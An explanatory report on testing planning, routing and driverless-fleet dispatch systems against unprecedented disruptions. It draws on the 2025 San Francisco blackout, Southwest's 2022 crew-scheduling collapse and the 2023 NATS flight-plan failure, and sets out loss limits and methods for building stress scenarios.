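# Testing planning and routing systems against unprecedented disruptions

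## Planning and routing systems, and what makes a disruption unprecedented

Planning and routing systems are computer programs that work out which vehicle goes where, how much stock to order and which crew works which flight. Companies have long used them as advisers, with a dispatcher or buyer making the final decision. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards software that places the orders and routes the vehicles itself. In this report, a decision system is software that chooses plans, routes or schedules and puts them into effect with little or no human review, together with the staff and communication links it depends on. The planner is the part that computes the plan. A decision system can fail even when its planner works, for example if the link that sends the plan to drivers is down.

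Companies usually test a decision system against past disruptions or ones that somebody has listed in advance. An unprecedented disruption differs from all of these in its size, its mechanism or its combination of parts. Such disruptions are rare, but Dai and colleagues argue that low-probability conditions can account for most of the losses to society, which makes average performance a weak guide.

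### The vehicle routing problem

Much of the research on planners concerns the vehicle routing problem. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard form, in which a fleet of identical vehicles leaves a depot, visits each customer exactly once, and returns to the depot. Each customer has a known demand, and no vehicle can carry more than its capacity. The task is to find the routes with the lowest total travel cost.

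Suppose a depot on a long straight road has two vans that each hold ten parcels. Five customers live along the road.

| Customer | Distance from depot | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 km east | 4 |
| B | 4 km east | 3 |
| C | 6 km east | 3 |
| D | 3 km west | 5 |
| E | 5 km west | 4 |

The best plan sends one van east to A, B and C with ten parcels (12 km there and back) and the other west to D and E with nine (10 km). No plan can beat 22 km, since any plan must include a drive to C and back and a drive to E and back. There are only 720 ways to divide five customers between two vans and put each van's stops in order, so a computer can check them all. With 100 customers, a common size in research, the number of possible orders for a single van has 158 digits. No known method guarantees the best plan in reasonable time as the problem grows, so practical planners rely on heuristics, rules that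 find a good plan without proving that it is the best.

If C orders one more parcel, total demand rises to 20, which equals total capacity, but no plan exists because loads of 4, 3, 4, 5 and 4 cannot be divided into two groups of 10. The depot needs a third van or a second trip, or a customer goes without. This sudden change from an easy problem to an impossible one is typical of planning under tight constraints, so good performance on ordinary days, or even rather busy ones, is a poor basis for predicting what happens just beyond them.

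### Four kinds of planner

A classical optimiser takes measured or forecast numbers and a goal written as a formula, and returns a plan that scores well on that formula. For the depot, the numbers are distances, demands and capacities, and the plan is a set of routes. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that orders stock. Its inputs are past demand, the expected delivery delay, the profit *p* on each sale and the cost *h* of holding a unit for one period. It calculates the average and spread of past demand, then sets a stock target intended to cover demand in a fraction *p*/(*p* + *h*) of periods. With a profit of 4 and a holding cost of 1, that is eight periods out of ten. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and deliveries arrive at once, the target is about 117 units. The rule orders the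 target minus what is in stock or already on its way, subject to a cap on large orders.

The optimisation is sound, but the forecast is the weak point. The rule averages demand over the whole history, so after fifty days at 100 units and five days at 200, it estimates daily demand at 109. The system therefore plans for demand close to the old level.

A learned routing solver is a neural network that learns its own heuristic from practice problems instead of using one written by an expert. The solver in *MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes as input each customer's coordinates, their demand as a fraction of vehicle capacity and, for some problems, the hours in which delivery must happen. It builds a route one stop at a time, giving every unvisited customer a probability and using these probabilities to choose the next stop. Training took 6,500 rounds of 10,000 practice problems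 each. According to Ba and colleagues, such solvers are attractive because they need less expert design and can run in parallel on graphics processors.

A language-model agent can use text as well as numbers. The agent that Baek and colleagues built to order stock receives the stock level, past demand, past orders and their arrival dates, the costs, and free text such as a product description and a calendar date. It returns an order quantity. The text lets it use general knowledge, for instance that swimwear is seasonal. Designers can also combine the agent with a classical rule, letting it either override the rule's recommendation or estimate the demand that the rule uses to set the order. In *SabreAgent* (2026), the language model only helps to design the ordering policy, and statistical forecasting and optimisation then place the orders. Nine of the ten published methods on its benchmark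 call a language model in every ordering period. Testers need to know which arrangement they have, because a model used only at design time cannot improve or worsen individual orders when they are placed.

In freight, the input is often a message and the output is an action. Slides from C.H. Robinson (2026), an American freight broker, describe an agent handling a shipment that lacks a pickup confirmation. The agent asks the carrier whether it collected the load, the carrier replies that the goods were not ready, and the agent works out the next step or passes the case to a person. For ocean freight, C.H. Robinson describes agents that suggest a port and an inland route when the shipper names neither. For a German factory, an agent might choose between Hamburg, Bremerhaven and Rotterdam.

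The software of a driverless fleet does two jobs, driving and dispatch. The driving software compares camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) with a detailed map that Waymo makes before it opens service in an area. It plans a path for the car, which a separate onboard layer then checks, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It can also send questions to a remote worker. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car sends a question about which lane a row of traffic cones closes, and the software keeps control of the car whatever the answer. The dispatch software uses ride requests, car positions and road closures to determine which car collects whom, where idle cars wait, and when the service stops.

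Evidence about how automated cars drive does not show how well they are dispatched. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary of new United Nations rules for automated driving, the driving task defined in the rules does not include choosing a destination and route. A fleet could pass a test of how each car drives and still send too many cars down the same blocked street.

### Out-of-distribution, for a planner

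Every planner is built for some range of conditions. For a learned solver, that range is explicit in the training distribution, the procedure that generates its practice problems. Training adjusts the network to minimise its average route cost over problems generated this way. Yi and colleagues, like most of their predecessors, scatter the practice customers evenly over a square. A classical optimiser instead has a design distribution, which consists of the demand history behind its forecasts, the delivery delays its engineers assumed and the settings they tuned. Conditions unlike those on which a system was built and tuned are out-of-distribution. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the term has no agreed precise definition, so a tester has to specify in each case what differs and from what baseline.

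The usual worry with an image classifier is that its input will change, as when engineers train it on daytime photographs and then run it at night. A planner's input can be clean even when the problem it has to solve has changed. In the five-customer depot example, the map changes if the bridge between A and B closes and reaching B takes a 20 km detour. Demand changes if every customer orders three times the usual amount. The constraints change if a battery fault limits each van to 11 km a trip, which puts C out of reach. The goal changes if there is a flood and E is a clinic that needs its parcels by noon, because a formula that counts only kilometres gives E no priority.

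Changes that a dispatcher would welcome can also produce inputs unlike those a neural network was trained on. Yi and colleagues point out that their solver receives demand as a fraction of vehicle capacity, so raising capacity from 20 to 250 with the same customers lowers the average input from 0.25 to 0.02. Their benchmark covers 179 shifted settings of customer locations, demands, capacities and delivery hours, which is unusually broad for the field, but none of the settings changes the goal.

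Different types of planner fail in different ways. A classical optimiser can recompute its plan when it receives the true new figures, so the danger is that its figures are out of date. A learned solver can return a poor plan even with the true figures because, as Ba and colleagues conclude from their tests, rules learned only from evenly scattered customers transfer badly. Baek and colleagues found that language models were good at noticing shifts in demand but sometimes mistook random noise for a shift.

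Failures and out-of-distribution cases also don't always coincide. A model can do badly on a rare case from its own training distribution, and a decision system can handle an unfamiliar one because another part of the system compensates for the model. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend judging the competence of the whole system in changed conditions, whereas much machine-learning research measures the accuracy of one model.

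### Size, combination and mechanism

An event can be unprecedented because it is larger than any on record. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's routine for dark traffic lights had worked in smaller outages before a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. This outage differed from earlier ones only in scale, which matters wherever a system relies on a limited resource, such as remote staff or kerb space.

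An event can also be a new combination of known parts. For example, a freight planner's record might include several port strikes and several heavy snowfalls, but never both in the same week. The planner moves containers by rail during a strike and holds them at the port during heavy snow. Each response works alone, but if the two events coincide, the snow rules out rail and the strike rules out holding containers at the port.

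A new mechanism is harder to extrapolate to. For example, an order might be lost on its way to a warehouse where deliveries have sometimes been late but have always arrived. The classical rule subtracts goods in transit from its target, so it keeps counting the lost order as stock about to arrive, and the warehouse stays short by that amount until somebody corrects the records. Testing the rule with longer and longer delays would only hint at this problem, because a record of delays contains no losses. Baek and colleagues include lost orders in their benchmark for stock-ordering methods and report that the classical rule cannot detect them.

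All these judgements depend on which record and test list are used. A power cut may be the worst in a two-year-old taxi fleet's records but ordinary in the electricity company's. Sometimes the easiest way to find a precedent for an event is to borrow an older organisation's records.

An unprecedented disruption can still be foreseeable. Everyone who has worked in delivery knows about rush hours, fixed departure slots and shop opening times. Yet Yi and colleagues report that earlier studies tested learned solvers almost exclusively on problems with delivery hours spread evenly over the day, as in training. Known disruptions can also combine in untested ways, since a list of 30 yields 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and few organisations test them all.

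### The terms of testing and the order of work

A scenario catalogue is the list of situations in which testers run a system. An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which the system's makers intend it to work. A driverless taxi's domain might specify certain streets, speeds and weather, and a stock planner's might specify daily demand between 50 and 300 units and no more than one supplier out of action. Most scenarios in a catalogue fall inside the domain, but they can leave much of it untested.

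The domain matters legally for vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the United Nations rules of June 2026 as built around a safety case, and AUTOCRYPT adds that the required level of safety applies within the defined domain. Much therefore depends on how the makers defined it. During a power cut, for example, the streets and weather may still match the definition, so whether the car is inside its domain depends on whether the definition mentions electricity.

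A stress test applies a chosen severe disruption and measures how the system responds. A fallback is what the system does when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping, handing over to a person, using a simpler rule or suspending service. Fortune (2025) reported that driverless cars are generally programmed to stop in uncertain situations. The freight agents in Exame's *Loadsmart traz ao Brasil 11 agentes de IA* (2026) act within rules set by the customer and send anything else to human specialists. Stopped cars take up road space and referred shipments take up staff time, so a test with one car or one shipment reveals little about a day when hundreds need the fallback at once.

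Testing a system against disruptions beyond the historical record has a natural order. Testers set limits before they see the results, since limits chosen afterwards tend to fit whatever the system did. They test the planner before the whole system, because a failure of the whole system is hard to trace without knowing how the planner behaves on its own.

1. Set limits. Write down the outcomes that must not occur whatever the cause, such as the clinic at E waiting more than four hours. These are loss limits.
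2. Build disruptions. Enlarge past events, combine them, and add mechanisms that the record lacks.
3. Search for failures. Start from a broken limit and work back to the events that would break it, which is a reverse stress test, or let a program hunt for them.
4. Test the planner. Give it correct information about the changed conditions and compare its plan with the best known one.
5. Test the whole system, with late or missing information, busy staff and the fallback in use.
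6. Weigh the results, allowing for the disruptions that nobody thought to build.
7. Decide whether to deploy the system, confine it to a narrower domain or hold it back.

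## Failures in service that earlier tests had missed

The San Francisco power cut of Saturday 20 December 2025 is an unusually well-documented case of a driverless fleet failing in conditions that a single car could handle. State regulators and the city both pressed Waymo for figures afterwards. Many are now public, but they are easy to misread, and news reports have mixed some of them up.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

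A driver who meets a dark traffic light in California should treat the junction as a four-way stop, halting and then taking turns with other traffic. Waymo's cars follow the same rule, but in some cases a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before going. Waymo says this precaution dates from its early deployment and has acknowledged that it no longer matched the size of the fleet. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the four-way-stop rule was sound, and the trouble came from the confirmation step.

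Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. For the first few hours, cars crossed dark junctions without notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited for an answer, which added to the congestion. This account fits the trip of one passenger, Michele Riva, who told Fortune (2025) that his car kept moving through quieter streets, even with people crossing on foot, but stopped at a very busy junction with dark lights, a minute from his destination.

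The table combines Waymo's filing with three other accounts because the timing matters for judging the fallback. Smart Cities Dive gives the times published by the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) describes text messages between the mayor, Daniel Lurie, and Waymo's chief executive. Mission Local (2025) records the public announcement.

| Time | Event | Source |
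|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First dark signals detected | Waymo |
| 1:09 pm | "Significant outage" begins, by the utility's account | Smart Cities Dive |
| About 3 pm | Outage peaks at about 130,000 customers | Smart Cities Dive |
| About 3 pm | Waymo's own sites lose power and it starts recalling cars | Waymo |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells a newspaper that service continues | Mass Transit |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests surge | Waymo |
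| 5:46 pm | Mayor reports a car blocking a fire engine | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service | Waymo |
| Soon after 7 pm | Waymo announces the suspension | Mission Local |
| 8:24 pm | Chief executive tells the mayor that all locations are clear | Mass Transit |

Waymo had about two hours between losing power at its own sites and the surge in requests, and it kept carrying passengers during that time. Its staff gave two reasons at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco. The company's protocol was to get riders to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips in progress, and PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Both reasons would apply in many emergencies. Suspending service also takes time to reduce the load, because cars may have to cross more dark junctions to finish a trip or return to their depot.

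Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, gave a different account of the early hours, telling the hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Lightsource also reports that a resident complained of a stalled Waymo moments after the lights went out, at 2:30 pm by its account. A few early stalls would be consistent with Waymo's statement that it saw no notable issues before 5 pm, but they would also have been a warning.

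### What the numbers count

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that when state officials asked on 9 January how many stoppages there had been, Waymo's representative refused to say, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later the company disclosed the count in its filing. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the outage area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it.

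Four per cent of 1,593 is just under 64, which agrees with the 63 manual retrievals in the hearing summary from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections awaiting human commands. That is a different measure, because the retrievals in Waymo's filing include cars that had parked out of the way, while many cars that blocked an intersection later drove off without being retrieved. Nobody has published the number of cars that stopped in intersections. SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which cannot be right if only 829 were in the area. It probably confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

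The 1,593 figure also has weaknesses. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says that only a manual review of each stop can show whether help was necessary. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. The figure also counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. A fire chief would want to know how many minutes cars blocked the road, which Waymo declined to say at the hearing.

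The 7,000 crossings also do not give a success rate. If every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been one long stop for every four or five crossings. The true proportion is presumably lower, but Waymo has not said whether it counts a car that waited ten minutes and then crossed as a success.

### Seventy people and one pool

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Some reports of the hearing mistakenly give 70 as the size of the whole workforce. The figure of 70 dates from February 2026. A Reuters analysis from December, carried by Cyprus Mail, put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, and the number of agents who worked on the evening of the blackout is not public.

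One agent for 43 cars can be enough on an ordinary day. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Waymo said that an agent handles a request in seconds and then returns to a general pool to help any other car. The cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Waymo decides how many agents it needs from request rates by city, time of day and expected mileage. A shared pool works well if requests in different places are unrelated, because a busy hour in Phoenix can coincide with a quiet one in Los Angeles. In a blackout, requests are related because hundreds of cars need the same help at once. The blackout may also have stopped cars from resolving requests without an agent, since a car that waits at a dark junction for confirmation depends on the agent's reply.

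The backlog also delayed answers on the telephone line that Waymo keeps for emergency services. According to SFCTA, the company blamed these delays too on the surge in remote assistance requests. City dispatchers called the line 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site summarising an investigation by the American magazine Fast Company, adds that the calls took nearly three hours in total, on a day when emergency calls to the city rose by 40 per cent. The investigation drew on hundreds of pages of records from public bodies in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix.

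The harm was concentrated in a few places. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. GSMinfo describes six cars blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews moved, but Carroll told the hearing that the city's responders had to move many. A fleet average would hide this harm, because a single car in front of the ambulance would have made it 40 minutes late even if the other 828 had behaved perfectly.

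Clusters are also harder to clear than the same number of scattered cars. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in photographs of the evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who responds to a blocked car can't get it moving until someone has dealt with the car in front. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may therefore have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

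### Did the cars lose their connection?

Accounts differ on whether the mobile network failed. CBS News reported that 5G service failed and that the cars lost contact with their base. Two days after the outage, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that Waymo had not explained why the cars stayed stuck for so long. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests and did not mention lost connections.

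Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith listed three possible causes: the cars had lost their wireless link, they had rejected the agents' advice, or the company had managed its queue badly. Later evidence suggests that a backlog was the main cause. A surge of requests can overwhelm agents only if the requests reach them, and most of the stopped cars eventually drove on without anyone visiting them. Parts of the city could still have had dead spots, and a weak link would have lengthened the delays. Waymo has not published records of each car's connection, which would settle the matter.

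Testing for a backlog requires many cars and few agents, while testing for a lost link requires checking what one car does alone. The car may behave differently in the two cases. Motional, another driverless-car company, told Senator Markey that its car moves to or keeps a safe position if it loses its link during a support session. A car with a working link might never start such a routine while its request is stuck in a queue, because it would detect no fault.

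### Unprecedented in size only

The blackout was larger than any the fleet had faced, but there had been warnings of the problems it caused. Fortune reported that the city's transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of robotaxi standstills in the months before the state approved the service's expansion. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that accounted for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. Smith described the road conditions that evening as "unusual – but still foreseeable".

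Waymo has not published how it tested the routine, so it may have simulated a large outage and misjudged the number of requests. The routine's success in smaller outages did not show how many requests a large one would produce. The missing test was to multiply the share of dark junctions at which a car asks for confirmation by the number of dark junctions cars would meet if a third of the city lost power on a Saturday evening before Christmas, and to compare the result with the number of requests the agents can answer.

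Waymo's remedies address that cause. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights surge, and the company can mark a region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Waymo's product director as saying that cars in such a region no longer need to request help at dark traffic lights. If this works, it removes most of the load that a power cut puts on staff, but it does little for other events that would make hundreds of cars request help at once.

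### Fireworks and floods

The next large jam happened without a power cut. After the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow, according to The Machine Record's incident register entry, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, quotes a letter in which the mayor told the state that the cars had struggled with growing crowds and traffic, got stuck in travel lanes, and brought traffic to a standstill.

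It is uncertain how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. Uber also wrote to the city blaming Waymo, but Uber is a competitor. The streets were already congested, and Waymo replied that its cars had served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches successfully. It would be hard to call the event unprecedented, because the date was known in advance and everybody expected crowds. The flat batteries are the most instructive detail. A battery that is sufficient for a normal trip can run down in a long enough jam, and the car then blocks the road and can't be moved by remote advice. A test of driving in dense traffic would miss this if it ended after twenty minutes.

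Flooding has caused a longer series of failures. In May 2026 floodwater washed a Waymo car off a road in San Antonio (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*, 2026). Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles over software that let cars drive into standing water, tightened the weather limits on its service and worked on further safeguards. A car in Atlanta still drove into a flooded street after a software update (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). By October Waymo said it had fixed the issues.

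Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November, with water three feet deep in some places, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). This time the cars mostly erred by stopping. One blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets and another stopped on Bayshore Boulevard, before Waymo paused the service at around 11 am. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* adds that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. This limited how many cars could get stuck but did not prevent the blockages.

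More cautious software makes a car less likely to drive into deep water and endanger its passenger, but it can also make the car more likely to stop at a shallow puddle and obstruct traffic. Waymo has not published a comparison, so it is unknown whether the changes after the recall contributed to the November stoppages. A test that counted only cars entering water would not have detected unnecessary stops at puddles.

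Floods were not unprecedented by November. Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service from 4 am, before the next storms arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* quotes a company statement that operating responsibly "means knowing when to stay off the roads." This is a sensible fallback for a storm with several days' warning, since the cars stop in depots rather than in junctions. But it depends on a forecast, and no one could have given the same notice of a substation fire or even that much warning of an earthquake.

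### Two aviation failures without machine learning

Such failures are not limited to driverless cars or learned models. In December 2022 a severe winter storm disrupted flights across the United States. Most airlines recovered within days, but Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation's consent order of December 2023.

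Southwest's difficulty was rescheduling its crews. Its aircraft and crews tend to travel through a chain of cities, whereas many competitors send them out from a hub and back. A cancelled flight therefore leaves a crew in the wrong city for its next flight, and each later flight on its list needs another crew. Southwest had optimisation software to fill such gaps. According to the airline, the software worked as designed but could not handle so many late cancellations. It repaired the schedule for upcoming flights and was not built to work through a backlog of flights whose departure times had already passed. Staff had to match crews to flights by hand, while pilots and flight attendants waited on the telephone to report where they were.

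The planner was then working with incorrect information about the airline's own resources. Even a perfect optimiser would not have helped, because a crew recorded as being in Denver cannot fly from there if it is in Chicago. Southwest eventually ran about a third of its schedule for several days to get crews and aircraft back into position, and returned to near-normal service on 30 December. Winter storms are routine for an airline, and Southwest had cancelled about 2,000 flights during another disruption in October 2021. The 2022 storm was larger than that event, but the failure mechanism was already in the airline's records.

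On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday, a single message triggered a failure of automatic flight plan processing at NATS, the company that provides most air traffic control in the United Kingdom. NATS described the cause in a preliminary report the following month, and an independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority published its final report in November 2024.

An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross British airspace. Two waypoints on the route (named positions that aircraft navigate by) had the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and the other in Normandy. The software had to extract the British part of the route. It found where the aircraft would enter British airspace, but the exit point did not appear in the plan as filed, so it searched for the next waypoint beyond the exit. It matched the code to the waypoint in North Dakota, which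 the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. The resulting British segment had its exit before its entry. The program had no instruction for that case and shut itself down to avoid sending false data to controllers. The backup system took over, ran the same software on the same plan and also shut down, all in less than 20 seconds.

Controllers had four hours of flight data stored, so aircraft remained safe. Staff then had to enter new flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual several hundred, and NATS restricted traffic to what they could handle. Restoring the system took about six hours. The on-call engineer was at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart, which did not solve the problem. NATS took more than four hours to contact the manufacturer. The disruption affected over 700,000 passengers.

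The combination had not occurred in the more than 15 million flight plans the system had already processed. It was foreseeable, though, because aviation bodies had known for years that waypoint codes recur around the world and had been trying to remove the duplicates. A program that generated valid routes with repeated codes, including routes whose exit point was missing, could have found the fault before an airline's flight plan triggered it.

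### Shared mechanisms

Four mechanisms recur in these cases, though not every case has all of them. One is that a rule can pass every test on a single unit and fail when many units apply it together. "Stop and ask if unsure" is a good rule for a car with an agent ready to reply, but not for hundreds of cars that are unsure at once. The flight-plan system had the reverse problem. It had processed 15 million plans one at a time without trouble, but nobody had established what one bad plan would do to all the others. A safer design would have set the bad plan aside for a person to examine and moved on to the next.

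Another cause of these failures is a shared resource sized for ordinary days. At Waymo it was the pool of agents and the emergency line, at Southwest the schedulers and their telephones, and at NATS the staff who could type in flight plans. Such a resource has spare capacity on normal days and rarely appears in a description of the planner, so a tester who looks only at software or only at normal days will overlook it. When requests arrive faster than people can handle them, the queue grows until the surge ends, so a moderate overload that lasts for hours can do more damage than a severe one that lasts for minutes.

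A stop that is safe for one vehicle or system can become unsafe when all of them stop at once. In Askhoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department said of Waymo's cars that "Their default is to freeze". Freezing may be the least dangerous choice for one uncertain car, but seven cars that freeze on one road block it. Stopping was also reasonable for each of the two NATS systems, but they stopped within seconds of each other and left the country with neither. Engineers call this a correlated failure, in which one cause makes many units fail together. A backup protects against a broken machine but not against an input that breaks every copy of the program. The pause before the November storms suggests that stopping everything can still be a good fallback if the operator chooses the time and place.

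The last failure is recovery that takes longer than the disruption. At NATS, 20 seconds of processing led to six hours of repair and then days of displaced aircraft and passengers. Recovery is often slow because it needs resources that the disruption has already used up. Retrieval crews have to drive through the jam that the stalled cars helped create, and schedulers cannot rebuild a roster while they are still answering calls about the old one. Even on normal days, calls from San Francisco's traffic management centre to Waymo take an average of about 20 minutes to resolve a problem, as Futurism reports from the Fast Company investigation. A simulation that ends when the power returns or the storm passes leaves out much of the loss, so it has to run until every car, crew and aircraft is where it is scheduled to be.

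## Setting loss limits and building disruptions the record lacks

Testers who choose their scenarios first tend to define failure by what those scenarios put at risk. For example, a team worried about a traffic-light outage will count the vans stuck at the lights, but may never count a van that blocks an ambulance beside a flooded road. Testers can avoid this by writing the loss limits first, without naming a cause.

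Bank supervision has a well-developed version of the idea. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2022), which supervises British banks and insurers, requires each firm to set an "impact tolerance" for every important service, meaning the most disruption to that service the firm can accept. Firms assume that a disruption will happen, regardless of its cause or probability. The tolerance must include a length of time and apply at peak times as well as on quiet days. To set the tolerance, a firm can imagine the service being unavailable for a day, consider what harm would follow, and lengthen the imagined outage until the harm becomes unacceptable. The firm then sets the tolerance just short of that point.

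Safety engineers work in a similar order. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes a hazard analysis method that starts with the losses anyone with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. Guidance on the method from ICAO (2024), the United Nations aviation agency, starts there too. The handbook advises against naming a component or a specific cause, such as brake failure, at this stage because analysts then overlook less obvious causes.

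### Three limits for an invented fleet

The example from here on is an invented company that runs 300 driverless delivery vans in a city divided by a river. The depot is on the north bank, two-fifths of the customers live on the south bank, and four crossings connect the banks. The vans carry groceries, parcels and some urgent medicines. When a van cannot work out how to proceed, it stops and requests help from a remote team of 12, one person for every 25 vans. The company sets three loss limits.

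| Loss limit | How testers measure it | Worst value on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency vehicle loses more than 2 minutes to the vans on one trip | Add up the delay from every van it meets | 15 seconds |
| No urgent medicine arrives more than 4 hours late | Stop the clock when the patient has it, however it got there | 40 minutes |
| At no moment have more than 10 vans stood in traffic lanes for over 15 minutes | Include vans waiting for a tow, and count until the last one is off the road | 2 vans |

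How losses are measured matters as much as the limits themselves. If seven vans each delay an ambulance by 30 seconds, a limit applied to each van separately could miss the patient's total delay of three and a half minutes. If cancelling an order stopped the clock on a medicine delivery, the software could meet the time limit without delivering the medicine.

The company can't choose these numbers alone, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The ambulance service has to say how much delay it can absorb, and pharmacists have to say when a late medicine becomes dangerous. In the *STPA Handbook*'s terms, the blocked ambulance is a hazard, which the operator can control, and the patient's death is the loss, which also depends on factors outside the operator's control. Testers measure the hazard because they can count blocked minutes in a simulation but can't determine from it whether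 the patient would have lived. The company leaves collisions off the list because a separate safety case covers how each van drives, and it records the omission.

The company needs both limits, because the medicine limit alone would give it a reason to keep vans on the road in a dangerous storm, and the limit on stopped vans alone would allow it to leave the whole fleet in the depot. The Prudential Regulation Authority similarly says that banks may sometimes do more harm by continuing a service than by suspending it.

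No fleet can stay within a loss limit in every disruption, so a limit that ignores probability could seem to require unlimited spending. The regulator avoids this by separating the limit from the decision about whether to accept a breach. Firms have to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, but they should also test scenarios in which they expect to fail. The board then decides whether each failure is acceptable and explains its reasons to supervisors, without changing the limit.

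### What to compare the results with

Comparing a disrupted day with an ordinary one shows what the disruption changed, but not how much of the damage the decision system caused. Suppose all four crossings are shut and a medicine reaches the south bank nine hours late. Testers should work out the best possible plan for the same closures. If even that plan would deliver the medicine eight hours late, better software could save only one hour, and the remedy is to stock medicines on the south bank.

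It is also worth testing a simple rule, such as recalling every van as soon as two crossings close. If this rule stays within all three limits and the planner exceeds one, the planner's added complexity is doing harm. For the ambulance limit, testers also need a run with no vans in the traffic. Without it, they would face the same argument San Francisco had after the July fireworks, when nobody could say how much of the gridlock the robotaxis had caused.

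### Five ways to build a disruption

With the limits fixed, testers can start to build disruptions. The table gives an example of each method for the fleet.

| Method | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch a past event | One crossing shut for 24 hours, when the longest closure on record is 6 | Events of a new kind |
| Combine known events | All four crossings shut on a Friday evening | Parts that nobody has listed |
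| Remove a function | No mobile network for four hours | Functions that still run but give false information |
| Sample from a generative model | 10,000 synthetic storm days | Days unlike those in the data |
| Ask experts or language models | A faulty map update marks every crossing as shut | Whatever they fail to imagine |

### Stretching severity beyond the record

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates how large rare events can get. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain its central result. For most familiar distributions, the values above a high threshold follow roughly the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. Testers can therefore fit a curve to the largest values on record and read off values larger than any of them. If a share *p*₀ of days exceeds the threshold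 *u*, the level that a smaller share *p* of days exceeds is about

*u* + (σ/γ) × [(*p*₀/*p*)^γ − 1]

Here σ sets the scale of the large values and γ sets the shape of the tail. A negative γ means the values have an upper bound, a γ of zero gives a light tail, and a positive γ gives a heavy tail, which makes huge values more likely.

Suppose the fleet has 1,000 days of records, and the worst delay at its busiest crossing exceeded 60 minutes on 50 of them. With a scale of 20 minutes, the formula gives these delays:

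| Shape γ | Exceeded 1 day in 1,000 | Exceeded 1 day in 10,000 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 114 minutes | 131 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 0 | 138 minutes | 184 minutes | None |
| 0.2 | 179 minutes | 307 minutes | None |

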